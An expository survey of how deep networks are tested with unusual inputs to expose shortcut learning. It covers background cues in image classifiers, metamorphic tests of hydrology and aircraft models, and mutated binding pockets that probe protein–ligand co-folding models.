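# Testing the Reliability of Deep Networks with Physically Implausible and Adversarially Shifted Inputs

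## What unusual inputs reveal about a trained model

A deep neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following written instructions. It can learn to name animals from labelled photographs, for example, or to forecast tomorrow's weather from past records. Developers usually judge a network by its score on examples kept out of training, but a network can score well by relying on something that merely accompanies the right answer, like the grass around a cow. To detect this, testers collect or build unusual inputs for which the intended rule and a suspected wrong rule give different outputs, then check which output the network produces. Researchers have run such tests on models that predict how drug molecules bind to proteins, forecast weather, generate video, interpret images or control robots.

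A cue is any feature of the input that a model's output depends on. A shortcut is a rule based on a cue that correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model for detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays that picked up on the chest tubes doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube can do well on archive images but miss collapsed lungs in the patients it is meant to diagnose, who do not have a tube yet.

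### How a network comes to follow one rule and not another

A network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes pixel values as input and outputs a score for each possible label. Training usually starts from random weights. A training program runs the network on labelled examples and computes a loss, a number that grows as the scores depart from the correct label. It then calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this process many thousands of times.

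Training searches for a function f that makes the average loss E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] small, where X is an input, Y is its label, and the average is over the training data. Any f with a low average loss meets this objective, whether it relies on the animal in an image or the grass around it.

Researchers usually check a model with an in-distribution test, which uses held-out data from the same source as the training data. Random shuffling gives both parts the same mix of animals and landscapes, so a coincidence that held in training also holds in the test. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: classify by shape, by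 the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer indicated the category, which showed that it had learned to use position. A convolutional network could not have learned this rule because it applies the same operations at every location in the image, so the rule a network learns depends on its architecture as well as the data.

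How a model handles unusual inputs can also depend on chance. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models with equally good held-out scores. They retrained models for images, medical scans, text and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights. The retrained models had similar held-out scores but different scores on tests aimed at particular features of the input.

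An older explanation for why models rely on the wrong cue is that the cue carries information the rest of the input lacks. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged cancerous, possibly knowing things the photographs did not show, so the best-scoring model on those photographs had to use the ink. The problem with cows and camels is different because the animal is in the picture, and a model can score as well by using the animal as by using the grass. Every separately trained copy of a model should therefore share the ink problem, whereas one copy's success on the cow problem is weak evidence that another will succeed.

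Finding a suspicious correlation in the data therefore does not prove that a model relies on it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, likewise cautions that an analyst may be able to identify the hospital or the scanner from a network's intermediate values even when the diagnosis depends on neither. Stronger evidence comes from changing the cue while leaving the clinical content alone, then checking whether the prediction changes.

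### Cows in pastures, camels in deserts

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard illustration, a thought experiment in which a network is trained on photographs of cows, mostly in green pastures, and camels, mostly in deserts. The network learns to label green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", so it fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach.

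Suppose the background agrees with the label in 95% of the photographs. One rule uses only the background. Another uses only the animal and misclassifies 5% of animals, regardless of the background. Real networks rarely rely on just one of these cues, so the table also includes a mixed rule that uses the background for 40% of photographs and the animal for the rest.

| Test photographs | Background agrees with label | Background rule | Animal rule | Mixed rule |
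|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| New data set with similar habits | 90% | 90% | 95% | 93% |
| Backgrounds assigned at random | 50% | 50% | 95% | 77% |
| Backgrounds swapped to contradict every label | 0% | 0% | 95% | 57% |

The background rule's score is the rate at which background and label agree. No number of additional photographs from the original source will separate the averages.

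Average accuracy hides differences between the two pure rules' individual answers. If their errors are independent, the rules disagree on about 95 of every 1,000 photographs, and each is right on about half of those. A tester who has labelled the backgrounds can separately score the 50 or so photographs in which the background contradicts the animal. On these, the background rule gets 0% and the animal rule 95%. Waterbirds, a data set of cut-out birds pasted onto land or water, can be split this way. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023), standard training reached 97.3% on average and 63.2% on the worst combination of bird and background. Scoring contradicting photographs separately requires background labels and some such photographs. Where cue and label agree perfectly, as with the stars and moons, the held-out data contain no contradicting examples,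 so the tester has to find or make them.

Swapping backgrounds also reveals more than randomizing them. With random backgrounds, a rule that uses only the background scores 50%, the same as a network that cannot tell the animals apart. With swapped backgrounds, the rule scores 0%, while such a network would still score about 50%. A model that gets every two-way choice wrong must be responding to something in the images that varies with the animal.

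The misleading case is the new data set on which background and label still agree 90% of the time. It involves a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the training data and the data at test or in use, so a developer who reports 93% on it will seem to have demonstrated robustness. But on 100 photographs, chance alone typically moves a score of 95% by about two points, which is as large as the mixed rule's entire drop. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) audited leading shifted data sets in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* and concluded that most do not disrupt the shortcut enough to expose it.

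### Four kinds of unusual input

A naturally shifted input is an ordinary recording of the world from a place, time or instrument absent from the training data. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained and tested a classifier on images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals. It misclassified 19.06% of animal images from the locations it was trained on and 41.04% from new locations in the same region, with the same species. The error still rose from 8.14% to 19.56% when they cropped the images to the animals, which suggests that the background was not the only cause.

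CounterAnimal, a later photograph collection, raises the same doubt. It shows 45 kinds of animal in usual and unusual settings, such as polar bears on grass, and CLIP models (networks that match images to text) do markedly worse on the unusual ones, according to *SwordBench* (2026). *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found that a gap remains even after the background is masked out, so some of it must have another cause. Natural photographs are realistic, but too many things change at once from one to the next. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) recovers some control by dividing CounterAnimal photographs so that each class has a single background in training and most of the test set inverts those pairings.

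Some inputs are physically possible but never seen in training. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, studied robot models that take camera images and a worded instruction and output arm movements. In simulation, they trained each model on two tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, and then gave it the instruction for one task with the viewpoint of the other. The resulting scenes were ordinary, but several models ignored the instruction and attempted the task that matched the viewpoint. A small model called SmolVLA did not ignore the instruction, but a variant with a different image-and-language component readily did. Because both were trained on the same demonstrations, inspecting the data alone would not have revealed this difference.

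A physically implausible input describes an object, state or event that physical law forbids or that would practically never occur. Arjovsky and colleagues allow for such cases when they ask for predictors that work in every environment, including hypothetical ones in which someone switches off the Sun. Such inputs help test what rule a model has learned, even if the event will never happen. In nature, cues often occur together. For example, cows mostly appear on grass, and pumas have four legs. An impossible input can separate cues that never occur apart in nature, and well-understood physics may also determine the correct answer. A failure on such an input does not necessarily predict failures on ordinary ones.

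An adversarial input is one that a tester searched for or deliberately built to make the model fail. The best-known examples come from small-perturbation attacks, which change an image too slightly for the eye to notice. Adversarial inputs overlap with the other kinds because "adversarial" describes how the tester arrived at the input, not what it depicts. The input may be a normal-looking panda, an unusual street scene or a pattern that depicts nothing. Because the tester is looking for failures, finding one proves that they exist but doesn't show how common they are.

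Implausible inputs are easy to confuse with implausible outputs. A predicted molecule with two atoms in the same place is an implausible output, and so is a generated video in which a cup sinks through a table. Ordinary inputs can produce such outputs, and a checker can often spot them without seeing the input. But a wrong answer to an implausible input often looks normal. For example, a model might say that a five-legged puma has four legs, which would be correct for an ordinary puma. A model can therefore pass every check on the physical validity of its outputs without using the part of the input that should determine them.

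### Two signs of a wrong cue

A classifier that identifies animals by their background can change its output when it should not and keep the same output when it should change. For example, if the pasture in a photograph of a cow is replaced with sand, the classifier may answer "camel". It may also still answer "cow" when the pasture is kept and the cow is replaced with a camel. A tester who makes only one of these edits will see only one of the errors.

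Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, formally define two kinds of error. Let D(x) be the model's answer to an input x and o(x) the answer of an oracle, such as a human judge. A model is too sensitive to an altered input x* when D(x*) ≠ D(x) although o(x*) = o(x), and too invariant when D(x*) = D(x) although o(x*) ≠ o(x).

In their cleanest demonstration, they trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 10, in 100 dimensions. It reached 100% accuracy, yet they could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its prediction. For photographs, they used a network that can also run in reverse. They combined the numbers that determine one image's label scores with all the remaining numbers from a second image, then ran the network in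 reverse. The result looked like the second image but received exactly the same scores as the first across all 1,000 categories. They found similar failures in a conventional network, so the reversible design did not cause them.

Standard accuracy tests rarely reveal that a model ignores the object it is meant to classify. In an ordinary test set, cows usually appear on pasture and camels in desert, so a model that ignores the animal can still tell the two apart by the background. Small-perturbation tests cannot detect this fault because they assume that the correct label stays the same and count any change of output as an error. They can even favor models that have it. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that classifiers hardened against small perturbations were more vulnerable than unhardened ones to edits that change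 the true label but not the model's output.

Many tests with implausible inputs check whether a model's output stays the same when it should change. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five models that answer questions about images, using pictures of well-known subjects and altered versions such as a five-legged puma. On questions like "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", the models were right for every original image but for an average of only 25.11% of the altered ones. Random guessing would have scored 50%. As with the swapped backgrounds, a score that far below chance suggests that the models relied on a cue, here the familiar look of the subject or its setting, and that poor perception was not the only problem. In the accompanying counting test, removing the background raised accuracy by about 21 points, so the setting was at least part of the cause.

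### History, 2013 to 2020

The modern work began with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network they studied, they found images that the network misclassified, even though these looked almost identical to images it classified correctly. Networks trained on entirely separate data also misclassified many of these images, which ruled out a fluke of one training run. Random noise heavy enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable left one network right about half the time, while much smaller changes found by search reduced its accuracy to zero, so the size of the change did not explain the errors. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) interpreted such results as a sign that classifiers with excellent test scores had not learned the concepts behind the labels. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the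 Deeper Riddle of Induction*, reviews later work, including the 2015 finding by Nguyen and colleagues that networks would label nonsense images with a high confidence score, which is the model's own estimate of how likely its output is to be right.

Researchers then turned from the attacks to the cues behind them. The work on camera traps and excessive invariance appeared in 2018. In 2019, as Buckner recounts, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on adversarial images alone and found that the networks still classified natural images well. Some of the patterns those attacks exploit are therefore useful for classification even though people cannot perceive them, which makes it harder to call every surprising cue a mistake. In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues grouped adversarial examples, cows on beaches and hospital-specific marks on X-rays under the name "shortcut learning", and pointed out that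 animal psychologists had met the problem long before. In one of their examples, rats seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for odour.

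## Stating the response a correct model should give

The experimenters in the rat maze could control for the smell of paint only once they suspected that the rats were using it. A test of a network also starts with suspecting that it relies on the wrong cue. Before the first run, the tester names that cue and the one that should determine the output, chooses a change to the input that separates the two, and writes down what a correct model would do.

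River-flow models show why the order matters. They compute the flow at the outlet of a river basin from daily rain and temperature, and many also take fixed facts about the basin, such as its mean elevation. Temperature is an intended cue because warmer air evaporates more water. But high basins tend to be cold, so a network could use elevation as a stand-in. Reichert, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models*, raised every temperature by 1 °C, left everything else alone and computed the change in flow:

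Δ = f(rain, temperature + 1 °C) − f(rain, temperature)

For warm basins without snow, they expected Δ to be negative, apart from brief rises when a flood peak arrives slightly later. Two hand-built models behaved this way. An LSTM, a network that retains information from earlier days in a time series, often predicted more water instead, especially during floods. It still generally fitted the recorded flows better than either hand-built model.

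Without a written expectation, someone could easily explain this result away by supposing that the network had learned from hundreds of other basins how the land changes in a warmer climate, and that the experts were wrong. Reichert and colleagues tested that possibility by retraining the LSTM on different sets of basins. When they used only basins with a mean elevation under 300 m, the response became mostly negative, as expected. The fit to past flows was excellent either way, but the sign of the response changed with the training data, which points to a fault in the model and not in the experts' expectation.

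### Three kinds of expected response

Let f be the model, x an input and T a change that the tester makes to it. If the change should not matter, a correct model keeps its output:

f(T(x)) = f(x)

For numerical outputs, exact equality is usually too strict, so the tester sets a tolerance ε and requires |f(T(x)) − f(x)| ≤ ε. *HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 37 tests of water models. One test supplies the same month of weather in daily, hourly and one-minute steps, and the runoff totals may differ by at most 10% of the rainfall. In a publicly released flood-forecasting LSTM, the hourly and daily totals differed by 73.8% of the rainfall. The network receives no information about step length, so it treats each hourly rate as a daily amount.

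Other changes should move the output in a stated direction:

f(T(x)) > f(x), or f(T(x)) < f(x)

If a tester enlarges the biggest storm in a weather record, a correct model must predict more runoff. Checking only the direction of the change is a weak test, so HydroTuring also requires the increase in runoff to be between 10% and 100% of the added rain. The same LSTM correctly predicted an increase, but 35 mm of runoff from an extra 526 mm of rain is physically wrong, because the soil in the test could hold only 320 mm. The test used an invented basin and filled in some of the network's usual inputs by formula, so it does not directly measure how the full forecasting system performs.

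Sometimes no answer is correct, and a model should decline or report low confidence:

f(T(x)) = "cannot answer", or c(T(x)) < τ

Here c is the confidence score and τ is a threshold fixed in advance. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 language models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. In each pair, one version was valid, and a changed value or assumption made the other physically impossible. They scored the two halves separately, which matters because a model that rejected every problem would get a perfect score on the impossible half. The tester also has to define what counts as declining to answer. Under the grading instructions in *AbstentionBench* (2025), a response counts as declining if it says "I don't know" or points out a fault in the question, but not if it answers the question as written without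 any caveat.

It helps to use more than one kind, because a model that ignores temperature will pass every test in which temperature should not matter.

### Where the reference answer comes from

A physical law is the easiest reference answer to obtain and applies most widely, since it covers states that nobody has recorded. It usually limits the range of correct responses without determining a single one. For example, conservation of water requires all rain to go somewhere, but does not determine how much reaches the river.

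The usual error is to apply a law where its conditions do not hold. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, tested a network that predicts the flow of a fluid past a cylinder. Mirroring the channel should mirror the predicted flow, but only if the channel is symmetric. In their data the cylinder sat 7.2 mm off centre, so a mismatch could not count as a clear failure. They then built symmetric channels without a cylinder, where the rule does apply, and the network broke it in all 18 runs. In the first run, the mismatch was about as large as the flow itself, whereas the network's typical one-step error on ordinary data was about 2%. Because those channels were unlike the training data, the result shows that the network had not learned the symmetry in general, but not that its ordinary forecasts are poor.

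The measurement error must also be smaller than the tolerance. An incompressible fluid cannot accumulate anywhere, but even the reference flow appeared to do so when Li, Yang and colleagues measured it on their coarse grid. They therefore chose not to test the network against the absolute law of zero accumulation.

A simulation can give a full answer where a physical law gives only a limit, but it takes computing time and misses whatever its equations leave out. An experiment measures the real system but covers few states. Ben Braiek, Reid and Khomh (2022), in *Physics-Guided Adversarial Machine Learning for Aircraft Systems Simulation*, had only 90 usable flight measurements of a wing's heating system, because a pilot may have to hold steady conditions for tens of minutes to obtain one. Sensor noise also limits how small a violation anyone can detect.

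Human judgement can cover almost any question, but written answer keys contain many mistakes. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded answers to difficult physics problems. Of 98 apparent model errors on the HLE-Physics benchmark, 86 were faults in the benchmark, four were grading mistakes and only eight were the model's own. To guard against such faults, Yang and Wang had two independent solvers verify every key and confirm that each flawed problem was impossible.

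A tester can try out a criterion, whatever its source, before applying it to a network. HydroTuring runs each test on models that obey the law exactly, which must pass, and on deliberately broken ones, which must fail. One test allows a model to leave at most 5% of the rain unaccounted for over ten years. The exact models lose practically nothing, and a broken model that loses 15% fails every time, even though it scored 0.93 on the standard measure of fit to a flow record, where 1 is perfect. No evaluated model lost more than 2.5% on this test, so any limit between 2.6% and 15% would give the same results.

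These trials also show how many inputs a test needs. A broken model that caps daily runoff at 25 mm passed the storm test on four of ten generated weather records, so the developers use three records for that test and require a model to pass on all of them.

### Checking relations when no answer is known

Many inputs have no reference answer. For these, metamorphic testing checks a relation between several outputs. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced it for ordinary software in *Metamorphic Testing*. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points on a map. If the map is large, a reported distance of 34 from c to a is hard to confirm. But if every road runs both ways, the distance from a to c must also be 34. And if b lies on the reported route, the distances from c to b and from b to a must add up to 34. Together these checks exposed a bug that the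 original output did not reveal.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, give the general form:

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

If the inputs satisfy the relation Rᵢ, the outputs must satisfy the relation Rₒ. In the route example, Rᵢ is "same map, ends swapped" and Rₒ is "equal distance". The rules that an output should stay the same or move in a stated direction are cases of this with two inputs. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that one such relation can check any number of generated inputs without labelled answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) applied the method to language models with "invariance" and "directional expectation" tests. In an invariance test, for example, swapping one place name for another should not change whether a model rates a sentence as positive or negative.

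When outputs violate a relation, at least one of them is wrong, but the violation does not show which. Outputs that satisfy a relation are consistent with each other but can still be wrong. For example, a route program that answers 34 to every question passes the reversal check, though it fails the check on the two halves of the route. Testers therefore need several relations that different faults would break.

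The relation may also be false. Cho and colleagues ran 561,267 tests on three language models and found violations in 18% on average. Of the 937 violations they examined by hand, only about 60% were real faults. Few relations are exact in language, since even a careful paraphrase can alter the meaning. Physics has more exact relations, but each holds only under certain conditions, which the tester must check, as the off-centre cylinder showed.

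### Physical rules and a search: the aircraft study

Ben Braiek and colleagues combined expected directions with a search for inputs that violate them. They studied two small networks trained on flight-test data from the aircraft maker Bombardier. The first predicts the angle of attack, the tilt of the wing against the oncoming air, from airspeed, weight and the positions of the slats and flaps, the movable surfaces that add lift at low speed. Its dataset had 1,338 flight points. The second predicts the temperature of the wing's front edge, which hot air keeps free of ice. Its dataset had the 90 points mentioned above.

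They first used physics to write rules for whether an output should rise or fall when an input changes. A slower or heavier aircraft has to deflect the air more steeply to stay up, so its angle of attack must rise. Retracting the slats and flaps must also raise it. With the heating on, the edge of the wing must get warmer if the air supplied to it is hotter or at higher pressure, if the outside air is warmer, or if the aircraft flies higher, where thin air carries away less heat. A higher airspeed must cool it. They left slats and flaps out of the temperature rules because their effect depends on exactly where the sensor sits. Another rule for each network required the output to stay nearly constant when the inputs changed only within a small tolerance.

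For each recorded flight x and each rule, a search program then looked for an altered flight x̂ that met the rule's conditions but produced the wrong change in output. If the output should rise, the size of the violation is f(x) − f(x̂), and the program counted it only if it exceeded a tolerance engineers had set. An earlier version had no tolerance and reported many trivial reversals. The program also rejected any x̂ outside foreseeable operating conditions, such as one with an airspeed the aircraft cannot reach at that altitude.

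The most productive search used a particle swarm, in which many candidate inputs move at once, each toward both the worst violation it has found and the worst that any candidate has found. Around the training flights, with about 903,000 candidates, the swarm found an average of 25,134 distinct violations in the angle-of-attack network, compared with 3,186 for random sampling. In the wing-heating network, the swarm averaged 3,885 and random sampling 67. These counts depend heavily on the search method, so they cannot serve as failure rates.

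To repair the networks, the researchers retrained them with an extra penalty for each violation. For a rule that requires a rise, the penalty is

max(0, f(x) − f(x̂) − tolerance)²

The training program added this to the ordinary loss and rescaled it so that neither term dominated. Retraining used violations found around the training flights. The researchers then rechecked violations found around held-out flights. Between 78% and 85% had disappeared for the angle-of-attack network, depending on the search method, and over 99% for the wing-heating network. Because these inputs were found before retraining, a new search might still have found other violations.

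Consistency with the rules did not always improve accuracy. Retraining on the violations found by the swarm doubled the angle-of-attack network's typical error on held-out flights, from 0.498° to 0.996°. Retraining on a much smaller set found by a genetic algorithm, which breeds new candidates from the best earlier ones, reduced the error to 0.444°. The Bombardier engineers argued that a physically consistent network with an error of 1° can be more useful than an inconsistent one with an error of 0.5°. But the error may also have doubled because the rules were too simple. They were meant to hold close to a recorded flight, but the search could push an input to the edge of its operating range.

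### When the right answer is not among the possible outputs

An image classifier with 1,000 labels has to choose one even for a blank picture, and some structure-prediction models have to place a drug molecule somewhere even if nothing would hold it there. Such models cannot abstain, so giving an answer is not a failure. The tester therefore has to state the expected response in terms of something the model can vary.

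Even when an edited input has no correct label, a tester can require the model's confidence to fall when the evidence is removed, c(T(x)) < c(x), or compare the model's outputs before and after the edit. If a classifier answers "cow" just as confidently after the tester paints out the cow, its answer did not depend on the animal.

A narrow reply format can also hide what a model has detected. Yang and Wang required each reply to carry the status "solved" or "cannot solve". In 11 replies, the model stated the flaw in the problem and answered a corrected version, but still marked the original as "solved". Software that reads only the status would miss the stated flaw. Yang and Wang later retested four models, replacing "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking the models to name and explain the flaw. Using both formats helps distinguish a failure to notice a flaw from a failure to report it.

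A test has no result when the model does not output the quantity that a law constrains. HydroTuring marks such cases "not applicable", a label that covers 49% of its 1,184 model-test combinations, mostly because the model does not output a required quantity. The flood-forecasting LSTM outputs only runoff and river discharge, so 26 of the 37 tests do not apply to it. It passed five of the other 11 and failed six. A pass rate therefore means little without the number of tests that applied, because a model can avoid failures by outputting fewer quantities.

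### Choosing a design

Which change to make depends on what the tester wants to learn about the model. The tester can combine designs, for example by searching for the most damaging conflict between two cues.

| Question | Design | Example | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the output depend on the mechanism that causes the real outcome? | Disable the mechanism | Remove the parts of a protein that hold a drug in place | The predicted position changes or confidence falls |
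| Does the model's rule still hold outside the range of past data? | Move beyond the record | Make the largest recorded storm ten times larger | Runoff rises, by no more than the added rain |
| Does the model distinguish possible from impossible events? | Show an impossible event | Pair a video of a ball bouncing off a wall with one of it passing through | The model rates the impossible video as less plausible |
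| Are there failures anywhere in the permitted range? | Search | Look through foreseeable flight conditions for a wrong change in output | No violation exceeds the tolerance |
| Which of two cues decides the answer? | Set the cues in conflict | Put a cow on sand | The answer follows the animal |
| Does the model need the evidence at all? | Remove the evidence | Ask about a picture without supplying it | The model declines or reports low confidence |

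## Testing protein–ligand models with disabled binding sites

Many drugs work by settling into a pocket on a protein and blocking the protein's normal activity there. A protein is a folded chain of amino acids, or residues. All residues share the same backbone atoms, but each of the 20 kinds has its own side chain, a group of atoms that branches off the backbone. The side chains around a pocket largely determine which small molecule, or ligand, will stay in it. Positively charged side chains attract negatively charged parts of the ligand, oily ones pack against oily parts, and together the side chains shape the pocket. Replacing them disables the mechanism that holds the ligand, so a model that relies on that mechanism should place the ligand elsewhere or report lower confidence.

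Co-folding models predict the shape of the protein and the position of the ligand together. The user enters the protein's amino acid sequence and the ligand's chemical structure. The model starts with random positions for all the atoms and corrects them in many small steps to form a structure. Developers train these models on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental structures. Older docking programs instead take a finished protein structure, try the ligand in many positions and score each one with an approximate physical formula.

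The archive holds many structures of closely related proteins with a ligand in the same pocket. A co-folding model could therefore score well by learning where the ligand goes in proteins with similar overall sequences, without using the atoms around the pocket at all. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tests for this shortcut. There was little reason to suspect it from ordinary scores. On one standard test, without information about the pocket's location, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of ligands correctly, compared with 38% for the best earlier method.

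### When a predicted position counts as correct

The usual measure of error is the root-mean-square deviation, or RMSD. As Walters, in *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, explains, the tester first superimposes the predicted protein on the experimental one and then compares the ligand atoms:

RMSD = √[(1/N) Σᵢ |rᵢ − rᵢ*|²]

Here N is the number of ligand atoms, rᵢ is the predicted position of atom i, and rᵢ* is its position in the experiment. RMSD is measured in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. Two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart. Masters and colleagues follow a common convention that counts a predicted ligand position as correct if its RMSD is below 2 Å.

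This criterion ignores the shape of the pocket. In *Benchmarking Protein–Ligand Cofolding Models*, the most accurate placement of a drug in the enzyme LRRK2 had an RMSD of 0.55 Å, but part of the surrounding pocket was in the wrong conformation. A fixed threshold also reduces a gradual response to a yes or no. Walters tabulates an earlier version of the pocket test, in which AlphaFold 3 predicted three complexes with three sets of mutations each. The RMSD rose in all nine cases but stayed below 2 Å in seven.

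### Three ways to disable a pocket

The main test case is CDK2, a human enzyme, with its natural ligand ATP, which carries energy in cells. Positively charged residues in the binding pocket hold ATP's tail of three negatively charged phosphate groups in place. Masters and colleagues selected every residue whose side chain has an atom within 3.5 Å of the ligand, not counting hydrogen atoms. They then replaced all 11 residues at once, in three different ways.

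"Removal" puts glycine at every position. Glycine's side chain is a single hydrogen atom, so the pocket loses nearly all its contacts with the ligand but stays open. "Packing" uses phenylalanine, whose bulky, oily ring takes up the space that ATP needs. "Inversion" replaces each residue with a very dissimilar one, chosen by the Miyata distance:

dᵢⱼ = √[(Δpᵢⱼ/σₚ)² + (Δvᵢⱼ/σᵥ)²]

For amino acids i and j, Δp is the difference in polarity and Δv is the difference in volume. Dividing by the standard deviations σₚ and σᵥ puts both differences on the same scale. The replacements all have distances between 3.16 and 5.13. Only three amino acids serve as substitutes, namely aspartate (small and negatively charged), glycine (tiny) and tryptophan (very large).

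| Residues in the CDK2 pocket | Removal | Packing | Inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isoleucine 10, valine 18, leucine 134 | Glycine | Phenylalanine | Aspartate |
| Lysine 33, lysine 129 | Glycine | Phenylalanine | Glycine |
| Threonine 14, alanine 31, aspartate 86, glutamine 131, asparagine 132, aspartate 145 | Glycine | Phenylalanine | Tryptophan |

The inversion formula has no term for charge, so it does not systematically reverse charges. In CDK2, it still makes the binding site less favorable for ATP, which is negatively charged. The 11 original residues include two positive and two negative ones, while their replacements include three negative and no positive ones.

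The tester then gives the model the mutated sequence with the same ligand and measures how far the predicted ligand lies from its original experimental position. A low RMSD, which counts as success on an ordinary test, is suspicious here.

### Predictions for the altered pockets

Masters and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. All four placed ATP in the correct pocket of unmutated CDK2, with RMSDs from 0.2 Å for AlphaFold 3 to 2.2 Å for RoseTTAFold All-Atom.

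After removal, all four models left ATP where it was. AlphaFold 3 became less precise and Boltz-1 shifted the phosphate tail slightly, while RoseTTAFold All-Atom came marginally closer to the original position, at 2.0 Å. After packing, RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 still placed ATP entirely inside the pocket, while AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved it somewhat but kept it at the site. Inversion barely changed ATP's position in any model.

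Several of the packed and inverted structures contained overlapping atoms, which are errors regardless of where the ligand actually binds. However, the models did respond somewhat to the new side chains. After inversion, Boltz-1 and Chai-1 both stacked the flat ring system of ATP against one of the new tryptophans, which is a favourable contact. They adjusted how ATP fit in the site but did not move it to a different one.

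CDK2 with ATP was in the training data of all four models, so they could have memorized it. The researchers therefore repeated the test on the enzyme MEK1 with an inhibitor, a complex absent from the models' training data, and replaced seven residues. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 predicted the original complex correctly and placed the inhibitor in nearly the same position after every kind of mutation. RoseTTAFold All-Atom misplaced the inhibitor even in the unmutated protein, so its errors on the mutated versions can't be attributed to the mutations.

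The MEK1 result shows that the fault can occur without the model having memorized the exact complex. But the inhibitor sits in MEK1's ATP pocket, and the Protein Data Bank also contains structures of MEK1 with ATP-like molecules there. A model could have learned from those structures where ligands bind in MEK1.

The broadest test used AlphaFold 3 on CASF-2016, a standard collection of 285 protein–ligand complexes. A program selected the residues by the same 3.5 Å rule and applied each of the three kinds of mutation. For each kind, AlphaFold 3 placed the ligand in the same position in more than half of the complexes it had predicted correctly before mutation. Masters and colleagues checked whether features such as protein family, number of training examples and ligand size identified the vulnerable complexes, but found no clear pattern.

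The models often left the ligand in the disabled site even when their confidence was high. They report a confidence score, pLDDT, that runs from 0 to 100 and estimates how well the predicted distances between nearby atoms match those in the true structure. Among CASF complexes with a score above 80, 78% had the ligand within 2 Å of its experimental position without any mutation, and between 42% and 52% did after mutation. AlphaFold 3 responds to the mutations in some complexes, but a user who trusts every score above 80 would still accept many positions for which the original contacts no longer exist.

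### Whether the ligand should really leave

Nobody had measured how ATP binds to these CDK2 mutants, so Masters and colleagues used simulation as the reference. Molecular dynamics uses a set of physical formulas, called a force field, to compute the forces between all the atoms, then moves the atoms a tiny step and repeats. In an ordinary run, a ligand may leave its pocket too rarely to estimate how often it does. Metadynamics adds an energy penalty to states the simulation has already visited, which drives the ligand out of the pocket and back in. The analysis then corrects for this penalty. A funnel-shaped restraint keeps the ligand from drifting across the rest of the protein. The researchers ran each 1,000-nanosecond simulation three times and counted the ligand as bound while it was within 2 Å of its original position.

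ATP was bound with a probability of 0.61 in unmutated CDK2, 0.42 after removal and 0.00 after packing or inversion. After removal, ATP can still contact the backbone, which glycine leaves intact, and nothing blocks its way into the pocket. The original position may still be the single most likely one, because the remaining probability of 0.58 covers every other place ATP could be. A model that leaves ATP in place after removal could therefore be right, so that result is only weak evidence of error. Leaving ATP in place after packing or inversion is much stronger evidence.

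The result for the larger collection does not depend on removal, since at least 42% of the high-confidence complexes kept their ligand position under each kind of mutation. But the pocket simulations covered only CDK2. A pocket full of phenylalanine rings can reasonably be expected to expel its ligand usually, but this is less certain for complexes in which only a few side chains lie within 3.5 Å of the ligand. Simulation is also weaker evidence than experiment, and this one put ATP in its natural position only 61% of the time.

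### Changing the ligand instead of the pocket

A tester can also keep the protein and alter the ligand. Glucose dehydrogenase holds glucose mainly through hydrogen bonds to the sugar's five alcohol groups. Masters and colleagues replaced the hydrogen on one alcohol group after another with a methyl group. Each replacement makes the sugar bulkier and leaves it with one less hydrogen for bonding with the protein. In the simulations, the probability of binding fell from 0.91 for plain glucose to 0.81 with one methyl group, 0.06 with two and 0.00 with three or more.

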